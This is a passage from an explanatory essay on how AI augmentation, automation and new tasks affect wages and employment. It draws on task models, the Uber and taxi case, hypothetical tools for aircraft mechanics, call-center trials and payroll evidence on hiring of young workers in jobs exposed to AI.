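### How much depends on the assumptions

The value of λ matters most. If λ were 1, the one augmented group and everyone else would get the same 1 percent raise. If it were 2, the augmented group would gain 5.5 percent and everyone else 0.5 percent.

The model also assumes full employment. In the even case, the 10 percent raise depends on everyone finding work at the new wages. But firms are often slow to cut pay and may lay people off instead, as in the wiring example. The average raise matches the rise in productivity only because firms in the model compete, so an employer with little competition could keep some of the gain.

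This scenario also assumes that spending patterns stay the same, but real households don't buy 10 percent more of everything when they become 10 percent richer. They may spend a raise on travel and medical care while filing the same number of tax returns. If every worker became 10 percent more productive and demand for tax returns did not grow, the country would need 9 percent fewer people to prepare them. Even equal augmentation could therefore displace workers in trades whose customers don't want to buy more.

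The assumption that workers can never take on each other's tasks exaggerates the harm most. When they can, a group whose pay falls becomes cheaper to hire for some of the tasks other groups do, which spreads the loss. In an example from Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, every group can replace every other group to the same degree. If the elasticity of substitution between groups is 2, the 8 percent fall in pay shrinks to about 1.3 percent, and everyone else gains about 1.3 percent.

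Once workers compete for tasks, the effect on pay also depends on which tasks the tool helps with. The figures above are for a tool that helps only with the tasks a group already does, such as a sturdier and lighter hammer for carpenters. A tool could instead make the same people better at every task in the economy. The three economists say examples are hard to find, but suggest technology that improves the sight of visually impaired workers. With the same numbers, such a tool raises the group's pay by 5.5 percent, because its members can now win tasks from other groups, and raises everyone else's by 0.5 percent.

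AI could resemble either one. A program that only speeds up a radiologist's reading is close to the hammer. A general assistant that helps the same person write, calculate and translate is closer to the second case, where part of the gain comes from doing work that others used to do. That kind of competition, especially between novices and experts, helps some workers and hurts others.

Models with more realistic workers predict better outcomes, though augmentation may not be the main reason. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) estimate a model in which people choose occupations and learn skills on the job, while AI augments some tasks, automates others and simplifies others. Average wages rise and inequality falls in every scenario they try, from slow to rapid AI progress. They attribute the fall in inequality mainly to simplification, which lowers the skill a task requires.

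### Why automation and new tasks move pay further

In the simple task model, augmentation changes the price of a group's tasks but leaves the group with all of them, while automation takes some away. If λ is 0.5 and a group loses 10 percent of its tasks to automation, its pay falls by about 20 percent, less whatever it gains from growth in the rest of the economy.

That growth can be small. A machine that does a job for 5 percent less than a worker is worth buying, but it saves little. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation, and they compare how much each technology reduces demand for a group's labor with how much it raises productivity. When λ is 0.5, augmentation reduces demand by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent gain in the group's productivity, while automation that saves 5 percent reduces demand by 20 percent for an equivalent gain. Augmentation can lower a group's pay,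 but so-so automation can lower it far more for the same benefit.

New tasks have the opposite effect. A better hammer lets carpenters do more of the same work, which lowers the price of that work, while a new task lets them spread their hours over more kinds of work, so they don't oversupply any one kind.

US data from 1980 to 2016 fit this contrast. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo divided US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born in the country. They compared changes in each group's pay and hours with the share of its tasks lost to automation and the share added by new work.

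| Change in a group's tasks | Pay relative to other groups | Hours worked per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lost to automation | −12% | −8.2% |
| 10% more from new tasks | +8.5% | +26% |

Together, automation and new tasks account for 67 to 84 percent of the changes in pay differences between groups, and for 53 to 68 percent of the changes in the groups' employment. Proxies for technology that only makes skilled workers more productive explain no more than a few percentage points of the pay changes. New tasks seem to have increased hours worked even more than pay, which matters if the concern is that people will have no work.

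These estimates measure relative pay, so a group could fall 12 percent behind the others and still earn more than before if automation had made the whole economy productive enough. They also cover a period before generative AI, when no single tool helped with as many kinds of office work. They are good evidence that losing and gaining tasks has greatly affected relative pay, but weaker evidence that augmentation by AI will have little effect.

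Economics lecture slides from MIT (2026) call the creation of new tasks "unambiguously positive for labor". In the task model, this is true for workers as a whole, since average pay and the labor share both rise, but not always for each group. When firms reorganize production around new tasks, they spend a smaller share of their money on the old ones. In the simplest version with λ at 0.5, firms adopt a new task once its cost falls below a certain level, but groups that get none of the new work gain only if the task costs less than a quarter of that level. Competition for tasks softens the effect on these groups, because workers who move into new tasks leave more of the old work to others.

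In the model, automation would also raise every group's pay if machines took the same share of tasks from each group, because average pay would rise and no group would fall behind. So automation doesn't necessarily make workers worse off, just as augmentation doesn't necessarily make them better off. The pay result assumes that markets are competitive and that firms can get as much equipment as they want at a constant cost. Owners of capital would also take a larger share of income, so the result doesn't address Brynjolfsson's worry about who controls the machines.

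In this model, the technology that comes closest to helping everyone equally augments no workers and instead makes machines better at tasks they already do. An example is a faster server in a data center that already runs without staff. Output grows, nobody's tasks become cheaper relative to anyone else's, and every group's pay rises by the same percentage.

### Two economies in which AI only helps

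In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) build two models in which AI automates nothing and is only a tool for workers. Neither model includes capital. Pay inequality can still grow in both, for different reasons.

In the first model, which Oettl (2026) explains in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, some workers have both AI skills and knowledge of their field, while ordinary workers have only knowledge of their field. Progress in AI increases the share of tasks in which AI skills are useful.

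Each advance in AI raises output more when more workers are AI experts. As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI adds 50 percent to an expert's output on the tasks it helps with, and nobody changes tasks. An advance that extends AI to another fifth of all tasks then adds 1 percent to total output if a tenth of workers are experts, and 5 percent if half are. A larger supply of experts also limits the rise in inequality, presumably because a more common skill earns a smaller pay premium.

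Training is therefore part of augmentation, since giving everyone the same tool doesn't help those who can't use it. It is unclear whether the skill to use AI will stay scarce. AI that can follow plain instructions may take less expertise to operate, but judging its answers still takes some.

Oettl offers preliminary evidence from research in the social sciences and humanities. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, subfields that already had a larger share of AI experts increased their lead. This is consistent with AI expertise building on itself. It doesn't test the main prediction, which is about productivity, because it measures the share of experts in each subfield rather than how much good research they produce.

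The second model covers all the other skills people have. AI changes which tasks a worker can do, and workers move toward the tasks that pay best, leaving some tasks with few people and others with many. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl find that productivity depends especially on the tasks with few workers, because these limit how much the other tasks can produce. They also find that wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into a narrow set of tasks.

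A small example shows why the thinly staffed tasks matter so much. Suppose three equally important tasks have 10, 30 and 60 workers, and λ is still 0.5. An AI tool that lets 10 people move from the middle task to the smallest would raise output by about 29 percent. A tool that lets 10 people move from the largest task to the middle one would raise it by only about 3 percent. Both tools give ten people a new ability, so counting "workers augmented" would miss this difference, which matters for deciding whom to help first.

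Software may already have a bottleneck of this kind. MIT Sloan's *Productivity* page reports a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code than those without, but their releases of new software did not keep pace. If the bottleneck is reviewing code or deciding what to build, helping programmers write code faster will do little to increase output.

Crowding affects pay more than output. The 60 people in the most crowded task compete for the same work, which keeps their wages low, and a tool that makes all of them faster at it doesn't help them move to other work. The tool that moves 10 of them to the middle task adds little to output but narrows the pay gap between the two tasks. Because different tools address bottlenecks and crowding, better AI can raise both productivity and inequality at one stage and push them in opposite directions at another, without automating any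 task.

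## Can AI help some workers without harming others?

A tool that makes electricians faster at wiring affects other trades only through prices and spending. But many AI tools let one group do work that used to belong to another, as the oximeter did for medical technicians. This benefits the people who gain the new ability but creates competition for those who already had it. How much the existing workers lose depends mostly on how many newcomers arrive and which part of the job the tool takes over.

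Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make the optimistic case in *The Turing Transformation*, whose title responds to Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap". Their central claim is that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation". A machine that takes over a rare, expensive skill hurts the few workers who have it but opens the job to everyone who lacked only that skill. If this is right, whose ability engineers copy matters far more than whether they set out to copy a human ability.

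### A trade with one hard task and one easy one

The model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's, describes a trade in which every product requires one unit of each of two tasks. Only skilled workers can do task 1 properly, but anyone can do task 2. Everyone has two hours to work and can earn an hourly wage w in self-employment. There are α workers for each skilled worker.

As an invented example that meets the model's conditions, suppose α is 3 and w is 0.2 units of the product. Two hours of self-employment then bring in 0.4 units.

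Before AI, a skilled worker spends an hour on each task and makes 1 unit. A generic worker is too slow at task 1 to be worth hiring for both. If the skilled worker did only task 1 and the generic worker only task 2, the pair could make 2 units, but the model subtracts a share β of that output for coordination and other difficulties of dividing a job. If β is 0.35, the pair makes 1.3. Working apart, they produce 1.4, because the skilled worker makes 1 and the generic worker earns 0.4 elsewhere. So the firm hires only skilled workers. Their pay is between 0.4, below which they would leave, and 1, which is all they produce, and it gets closer to 1 the scarcer they are.

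Now an AI program can do task 1 at a cost c of 0.3 per unit. Any worker can then spend both hours on task 2 and produce 2 × (1 − 0.35), or 1.3 units. The AI costs 0.3 × 1.3, or 0.39, which leaves 0.91. If competition between firms passes all of that on to workers, everyone earns the same 0.91.

| | Pay before AI | Pay with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the two generic workers | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| The skilled worker | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.91 |
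| All three together | 1.20 to 1.80 | 2.73 |

The two generic workers more than double their pay, gaining 1.02 between them. A skilled worker who was earning close to 1 loses up to 0.09, while one who had bargained badly gains. The generic workers could cover the skilled worker's loss with less than a tenth of their combined gain, though nothing in the model requires them to.

Acemoglu's original version sets α at 1, so everyone in the trade is already skilled and AI can't open it to new workers. With the same costs, a worker yields 0.91 with AI and 1 without it, so the firm doesn't adopt the AI. Skilled workers can still lose from the threat of adoption. If the firm could find people to work alongside the AI for 0.4, it would keep 0.51, so it would have no reason to pay a skilled worker more than 0.49, and pay could fall by half even though the firm never installs the AI. That is the worst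 case, since the firm would have to recruit those people from the same workforce it is bargaining with, but Agrawal and colleagues accept that the threat of AI can lower skilled pay.

The model overstates the harm to skilled workers in some ways. It assumes the whole trade switches to AI at once, but with these numbers a skilled worker doing both tasks still makes 1, compared with 0.91 with AI. A sensible firm would keep its skilled workers doing both tasks and use the AI for newcomers. If the AI were cheaper, with c at 0.2, everyone who used it would earn 1.04, and even the best-paid skilled worker would gain. So a tool that removes a barrier to entry can, in principle, avoid harming anyone.

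That result depends on the product's price, which the model holds fixed. In the example with three workers, the trade's output nearly quadruples, from 1 to 3.9, and customers still pay the same for each unit. In real trades, prices fall when output grows that much. A 56 percent fall would put generic workers back at 0.4, and skilled workers would lose far more than 0.09 whether or not they used the AI. The AI's seller could also take the gain. Without competitors, it could raise c to about 0.69, and a generic worker using the AI would then earn no more than in self-employment.

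### Taxi drivers and their new competitors

Since 1865, London's taxi drivers have had to pass the Knowledge, a test on the city's streets. Most study for it for three or four years. Agrawal and colleagues treat finding the way as task 1 and driving as task 2. Phones now find the way for free. Uber and Lyft combined digital maps with an app for hailing cars, which let almost anyone with a car compete with professional drivers.

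According to the same paper, the United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times that number drove for Uber alone. This comparison counts part-time drivers the same as full-time ones. Acemoglu and colleagues give a more cautious figure, a rise of around 60 percent in the employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs between 2000 and 2018. They also report that these drivers' average earnings fell relative to the rest of the economy over that period.

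The two groups of economists largely agree on what happened. Agrawal and colleagues count ride-hailing as a success because the newcomers far outnumber the drivers whose skill lost its value. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that it created opportunities for millions of people, but they don't consider it pro-worker because it made the existing drivers' expertise freely available to anyone.

Even if many workers gain, each may not gain much. In the two-task example, there were only two generic workers for every skilled one, and both ended up well paid. There are far more than two potential Uber drivers for every taxi driver, so competition among them keeps their earnings close to what they could make elsewhere. Probably many people gained a little, while a smaller number who had spent years memorizing streets lost a lot. The new drivers' gains may not last either, because the AI in the model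 does only task 1, while driverless taxis also do the driving.

*The Turing Transformation*, the Brookings policy brief in which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb first published the argument, gives other examples. Diagnosis is the skill that most sets doctors apart, so if AI could diagnose, nurses could take on much more of a patient's care. In 2021 the United States had about 760,000 jobs for physicians and surgeons, with a median income above $200,000, and some 3 million jobs for registered nurses. The brief also cites a study of eBay in which machine translation raised sellers' exports by 17.5 percent, which helped sellers who spoke only one language and presumably hurt translators. In call centers, AI that suggests answers has helped the least experienced agents most.

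The brief also describes augmentation that harmed some workers. Personal computers and the internet did things that no person could do, which makes them augmentation in the sense that Brynjolfsson recommends. Yet they mainly raised the pay of educated people who were already doing well, while bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers lost routine work to them. The three economists admit that one could as easily call computers automation, which weakens the example a little but also supports their view that you can tell very little from the label about who gains.

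### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues come close to the same conclusion from the opposite direction. They imagine a third tool besides the one that helps junior mechanics with senior mechanics' repairs and the one that trains mechanics for spacecraft. This tool, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, is a hard hat with cameras, microphones and heat sensors, and a program that tells the wearer what to do next. Its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain an airliner.

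The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, and their median pay was $79,000. They earn this much because the work requires vocational training and federal exams.

| Tool | Who gains | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Automator: directs untrained workers | People who would otherwise hold lower-paid jobs; airlines and their customers; pilots and crew, who spend less time grounded | Trained mechanics |
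| Assistant: advises trained mechanics and does their paperwork | Junior mechanics above all; any mechanic facing a rare fault | Senior mechanics, who get new rivals |
| Liftoff: trains mechanics to service spacecraft | Mechanics who change fields; space companies | Almost nobody at first |

The Automator resembles the taxi case. Acemoglu and colleagues classify it as pure automation, but they grant that it would probably open the trade to people who now earn less. Agrawal and colleagues would say it augments those people. The two descriptions agree on the facts, and the choice between them probably wouldn't matter to a mechanic who had lost a $79,000 job.

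The Assistant is the most realistic of the three, and it resembles Schneider Electric's real tool for electricians. While discussing that tool, Acemoglu and colleagues concede that it is rare to improve one group's capabilities without creating new competition for another. This is a large concession because most of the AI tools that companies advertise as assistants work by giving less experienced workers some of what more experienced workers know.

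Liftoff avoids the problem because, in the example, almost no one works in spacecraft servicing. It might even help mechanics who never use it, because mechanics become slightly scarcer each time one leaves for the space industry. But that industry would have to hire thousands of them before the effect on airlines was noticeable.

But Acemoglu and colleagues point out that today's trainees will be established technicians in a few years, and may then resent a "Liftoff II" that trains their competitors even faster. They say this worries them less because people who love free markets in theory tend to dislike facing competition themselves. That's fair, but it applies equally to the senior mechanic whose rivals have the Assistant. A possible defense of treating the two cases differently is that the space technicians would join a field they knew to be changing, while the senior mechanic trained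 under rules that had held for decades.

### Can a skill be both common and scarce?

Gans, one of the three economists behind the two-task model, objects that spreading a skill tends to make it less scarce, and that nobody called universal education bad for workers when it did this. Reading and writing paid very well when few people could do either, but they stopped being special once schools taught everyone.

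He concedes that spreading a skill could lower workers' total income. A small guild of experts can earn more in total than a larger group of equally able people, just as an industry with one seller makes more profit than the same industry with many. But he thinks economists who favor wider opportunity should not hold it against a technology that it makes a skill less scarce.

The best reply is that a skill's scarcity depends on demand as well as on how many people have it. If twice as many people have a skill and three times as many jobs require it, the skill is both more common and scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues give the good example of data science, a job title that dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median earnings of $113,000, because companies' demand for people who could handle large amounts of data had grown along with the supply. A technology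 can therefore create demand for a skill while also helping people learn it.

This answers Gans's argument for new tasks but not for tools like the Assistant, which spread an existing skill without necessarily creating more work for it. New work also doesn't necessarily go to the people who lost the old work. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work in the United States appeared across roughly the same range of occupations as existing work, including skilled factory and office jobs. After 1980, automation took work mostly from production and clerical staff, while much of the new work was professional, technical or managerial, including jobs in data science that few laid-off machine operators could take.

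The comparison with schools has limits too. Mass literacy took generations to spread, so a scribe's children had time to choose another trade, but an airline could equip every hangar with the Automator in a year or two. People who learn to read also keep the ability for life, while a worker who follows the Automator's instructions may learn very little and be as unskilled as before if the airline cancels the subscription. A tool that teaches is much closer to Gans's classroom than one that only gives instructions.

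### Easy tasks and hard tasks

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) offer a way to predict which workers a technology will help that depends little on how many tasks the technology takes over. They compare two kinds of clerk who both did a lot of routine work that computers could do. Most earlier theories would have predicted similar outcomes for both.

| | Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
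|---|---|---|
| What computers mostly took | The simpler tasks, such as basic bookkeeping | The more expert tasks, such as flagging items below a set price |
| What was left | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing |
| Average hourly pay after inflation, 1980 to 2018 | $13.07 to $18.17 | $14.30 to $12.43 |
| Jobs, 1980 to 2018 | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | 0.54 million to 1.48 million |

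Autor and Thompson assume that a worker must be able to do every task in a job that machines don't do, so the hardest remaining task limits who can enter. Automating the hard tasks lets more people qualify, which raises employment and lowers pay. If the easy tasks are automated instead, the remaining workers spend all their time on work that few others can do, and their pay rises. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson applying this to taxis, where satellite navigation brought "lower wages, but many more drivers".

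In their mathematical model, automation always increases output but is never a Pareto improvement, a change that helps somebody and harms nobody. The model ranks tasks by difficulty from 0 to 1, and machines can do every task up to a level I. Each occupation has a hardest task, and each worker can do tasks up to some level. Suppose I rises from 0.60 to 0.61. An occupation whose hardest task lies between those levels no longer needs any expertise, so anyone can enter it and its pay drops to the level of unskilled work. Everyone else's pay rises because machines have made the economy more productive.

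A worker at level 0.8 therefore gains from every advance until machines reach 0.8, then loses the whole premium at once. Before that point, the worker could truthfully report for years that automation had been good for them.

The claim of "never" depends on strong assumptions. The model has no new tasks, which rules out anything like Liftoff, and it assumes that machines take over tasks in order of difficulty, which AI notoriously does not do. It also assumes that customers respond strongly when an occupation's work gets cheaper. If they don't, bookkeepers may have lost jobs for the same reason as some electricians in the wiring example, because computers let fewer people do all the bookkeeping that anyone wanted. Autor and Thompson accept this as a plausible alternative.

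To test the idea on all kinds of jobs, the researchers measured expertise by counting words, since experts use terms that are rare in ordinary writing and specific to one field. "Luminance", for instance, is almost a thousand times less common than "color". "Mop" also counted as an expert word at first, so they corrected the measure with a list of words that fourth graders know. They scored the tasks in official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018, identified which tasks had disappeared or been added, and compared the results with pay and employment in 303 occupations.

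A one standard deviation increase in the expertise an occupation required was associated with an 18 percent rise in pay. Pay rose when an occupation lost easy tasks or gained hard ones, and fell when it lost hard tasks or gained easy ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction from expertise. Occupations that gained tasks without a change in expertise tended to employ more people and pay more. The measure of expertise is crude, since vague task descriptions like "prepare plans" give executives low scores, but such errors would normally hide a pattern rather than create one.

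These occupational averages can mislead about what happened to individual workers. Average pay for bookkeepers rose partly because half a million of the jobs disappeared, and the people who used to do the simple bookkeeping dropped out of the average. Many of the new inventory clerks may have come from jobs that paid even less. This helps explain two findings that seem to conflict. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo estimate that demographic groups that lost tasks to automation fell well behind, while Autor and Thompson find no clear fall in pay in occupations that lost tasks, once they account for expertise. If a bookkeeper became a cashier in 1995, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo still count her in her demographic group, but Autor and Thompson no longer count her among bookkeepers.

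So automating the hard tasks hurts the workers who had mastered them, while automating the easy tasks shuts out people who could have done only those. The lecture slides from MIT illustrate the choice with a hypothetical occupation that loses a quarter of its tasks. Productivity rises in either case, but pay rises only if the lost tasks were easy, and employment rises only if they were hard.

Real tools often take away easy work and also make hard work easier. The aircraft Assistant fills in compliance forms, which is easy work, so losing it should raise mechanics' pay. It also suggests a diagnosis, which makes the hard part of the job easier and should lower the pay of the mechanics who were best at diagnosis. Which effect is larger would depend on how good the diagnoses are, which changes with every new model. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the same ideas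 to much more capable AI and consider it very difficult to know which occupations will thrive.

### When growth is large enough to cover the losses

A worker can lose an advantage over others and still earn more than before if the whole economy grows enough. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) try to estimate whether AI will bring that much growth.

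In their model, people have five kinds of skill: manual, math, social, technical and verbal. People choose each year among 93 groups of occupations and learn by doing tasks that are a little too hard for them. The two economists estimated how skills affect pay from a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979. Then they asked several language models about each of 19,530 tasks: how much time AI would save, whether it could do the task alone, and how much skill a person using AI would still need. The last question measures simplification, which corresponds closely to expertise-leveling.

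They repeated the questions for slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate scenario, AI cuts the time tasks take by about a quarter and can do 22 percent of tasks by itself. The most common change in the skill a task requires is a drop of one step on a seven-step scale.

The measure of inequality is the 90-10 ratio, which divides the wage of someone who earns more than 90 percent of workers by the wage of someone who earns more than 10 percent of workers. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress, 24 percent with moderate progress and 33 percent with rapid progress. If the higher earner makes five times as much as the lower one today, they would make 3.8 times as much with moderate progress.

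In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent. Augmentation adds about 22 percentage points and automation about 8, while simplification subtracts about 3 because people learn less from easier work. But without simplification, inequality would rise slightly instead of falling. The tools that help low earners most therefore also make high earners' skills less scarce.

High earners mostly don't become poorer in this scenario, but their lead over low earners shrinks, because wages at the 99th percentile hardly change while those at the bottom rise a great deal. Verbal skill loses the most value, and manual and math skills lose the least. Among college subjects, engineering and architecture gain relative to others, while law, political science and philosophy lose. Total pay shrinks in office and administrative work. Telemarketers are among the hardest hit, since AI can do all 12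 of their tasks.

In the moderate scenario, current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 percent raise over the rest of their working lives, after accounting for the cost of changing occupation. The gains vary most among older workers, who have less time to recover if they built up the wrong skills. When Althoff and Reichardt remove augmentation from the model but keep automation and simplification, the average worker still gains 11 percent, but a small group ends up worse off. These results are the best evidence that AI could help nearly everyone, and they come from a model in which augmentation accounts for most of the increase in pay.

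However, the model includes a cost of switching jobs but no unemployment, so a telemarketer who has to find other work never spends a year looking. Wages are also the only income in the model, so the incomes of AI company owners could rise far above everyone else's without affecting the 90-10 ratio. The forecasts rely on language models' predictions of what AI will be able to do. Qwen 2.5, which supplied the ratings for the main wage estimates, dates from 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that its assumptions about moderate progress may already be out of date.

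Althoff and Reichardt checked the simplification ratings against job advertisements. Before 2022, the occupations they expected AI to simplify most showed no unusual trend in the expertise employers asked for. Afterwards, employers in those occupations asked for less and less. That is encouraging for the theory, although AI-written advertisements may explain some of the change in wording.

The most fragile assumption is that everyone starts using AI at no cost. Using 2024 survey data, Althoff and Reichardt estimate that adoption takes up 22 to 28 percent of a worker's output in time, training and reorganization, with the highest cost for the slowest learners. When they include these costs, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. That growth is too small to make up for the pay people lose as their skills become less scarce, so if pay at the bottom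 rises noticeably, some people higher up must earn less than they would have without AI. They expect adoption costs to fall as the technology matures, so they consider these estimated gains conservative. But even at half the cost, many experienced workers could still end up with lower wages because of AI.

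## What has happened so far to workers in jobs that use AI?

Althoff and Reichardt project wage gains, and their projections can now be compared with the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In customer service, AI assistants have mostly helped weaker workers catch up with better ones. Few employers seem to have laid people off because of AI, and Danish records to the end of 2024 show no effect on the pay of people who use chatbots. But American firms have been hiring fewer young people into the jobs most exposed to AI, and economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

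### Who does better work with an assistant

Most discussions start from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a call-center study. A software company gave about 5,000 support agents a program that suggested replies, with some agents getting it earlier than others. Agents who had it resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least skilled and least experienced gained the most. The likely reason is that the program's suggestions reflected the best agents' habits and spread them to other agents. The study's main weakness is that the company chose who got the program first instead of assigning it at random.

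A larger trial at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, did assign the tool at random. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,940 agents who handled returns, refunds and late deliveries by text chat. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution. These agents could send its message with one click, edit it or ignore it, and they used it in roughly a fifth of their chats.

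On average, the assistant made a small difference. Agents with the assistant identified the problem 7.9 percent faster, but the whole chat was only 1.1 percent shorter. Customers rated the service 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. They came back with the same problem within three days as often as before, probably because the assistant didn't let agents fix anything they couldn't fix before.

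The averages hide large differences between agents, whom Ni and colleagues ranked by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents, by earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | no clear change |
| Top fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 |

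The best agents did worse: more of their customers were dissatisfied, and slightly more came back with the same problem. The call-center study had found smaller gains for skilled agents, but a clear loss of quality is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes one tool can help everyone in a trade.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that already worked for top agents. Agents at Alibaba handle two or three chats at once. When top agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats, often starting on another customer's problem, and took 9 percent longer to reply to the customer they had left. More of those customers came back within ten minutes. The suggestions top agents received were no worse than those other agents received, and top agents relied on the suggestions less often.

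The delays make a real loss plausible, but the sizes in the table look too large. An agent received only about 33 ratings in four weeks, so some of the bottom fifth had had a bad run and would have improved anyway. Yet the assistant's estimated benefit, 0.81 points, is as big as the total rise in ratings for bottom-ranked agents who had it, from 2.18 to 2.98. That would mean bottom-ranked agents without the assistant didn't improve at all, which is hard to believe. The estimated effects at both the top and the bottom may include some ordinary ups and downs in ratings.

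Agents in the trial had been in the job for about four months on average, and none had reached a year, so the "top" agents were talented beginners. Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the trial ended, so it is impossible to know whether the best agents would have adapted to it.

Neither study shows what happened to pay, and both cover only people who already had the job. An AI assistant that brings a beginner up to standard in a month could encourage a firm to hire more beginners or let it manage with fewer. Economists have turned to payroll records to find out which has happened.

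### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, use records from ADP, a payroll provider. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sort occupations into fifths by exposure to AI.

The payroll records show no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as warning that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. The records show no displacement on that scale so far.

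People aged 22 to 25 have fared worse. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19 percent lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

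The employment gap between young people in jobs exposed to AI and those in less exposed jobs comes from hiring, which has slowed more in exposed jobs. The rate at which young people leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Employers described a similar pattern of few layoffs but reduced hiring in interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which covers 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the hiring cuts came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would once have needed. One company reduced the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent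 after it set up an AI agent to check documents. These companies are Anthropic's own customers, so they are probably further along with AI than most firms, but they identify AI as the reason for hiring less, which payroll records can't show.

So far, pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference by age or exposure to AI in how base salaries have changed, although their data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

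In the same paper, the three economists also distinguished augmentation from automation. For each occupation, they used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude to separate conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works through it with the AI. They call the collaborative kind "complementary" because "augmenting" has a different technical meaning in growth economics.

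Young workers have done badly in jobs where people mostly hand tasks over to AI. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use is associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25, and the difference is smaller for older workers. Collaborative use has no clear relation to young workers' employment, but is associated with growth about 2 percentage points higher for workers aged 41 to 49.

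This is the best evidence from real employment that the distinction matters. It is more encouraging for people in their forties than for graduates, because collaborative use seems to have prevented job losses among young workers but not increased their employment. The economists suggest that AI substitutes for what people learn from courses and textbooks, and complements what they learn on the job. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, but also in occupations that employ many graduates, and the data can't separate the two effects.

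### Interest rates, overhiring and other suspects

None of this proves that AI is responsible, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge, because a lot else happened to the American labor market in 2022. They test several other explanations, each time by comparing occupations that were similarly affected by the alternative cause. The table shows how much employment at ages 22 to 25 has fallen in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in a sample of firms that goes back to 2018.

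| What the comparison allows for | Relative change in young people's employment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8% |
| Remote work | −15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1% |
| All three together | −8.0% |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and companies often hire less when borrowing costs more. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates tend to be in fields like construction, where AI can do little. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same three economists concluded that rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much in exposed jobs. The gap has also kept growing since rates came down. However, their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from the years before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods,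 so it may miss the effect of higher rates on software firms.

Overhiring explains more of the decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and by November 2022 relative employment was roughly back to its 2018 and 2019 level. A correction should have stopped there, but the relative decline continued for more than three years. Excluding technology companies or computer occupations hardly changes the results, so the decline is not limited to the technology sector.

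Frank and colleagues (2026) object that jobs exposed to AI were already deteriorating before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends differed before then, which is a good reason not to attribute the whole gap to AI.

The disagreement over remote work is harder to settle. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that much of the link between AI and hiring disappeared once they accounted for working from home. Beginners are harder to train over video calls, so firms that went remote might have stopped hiring them for reasons unrelated to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated this analysis as closely as they could with payroll records, the link remained. The two teams used different data and measured seniority differently, so either could have detected something the other missed.

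Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half. With all three factors included, the remaining 8 percent could easily be chance. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be good at exactly what universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The gap also appears among jobs that employ few graduates, so education can't be the whole explanation.

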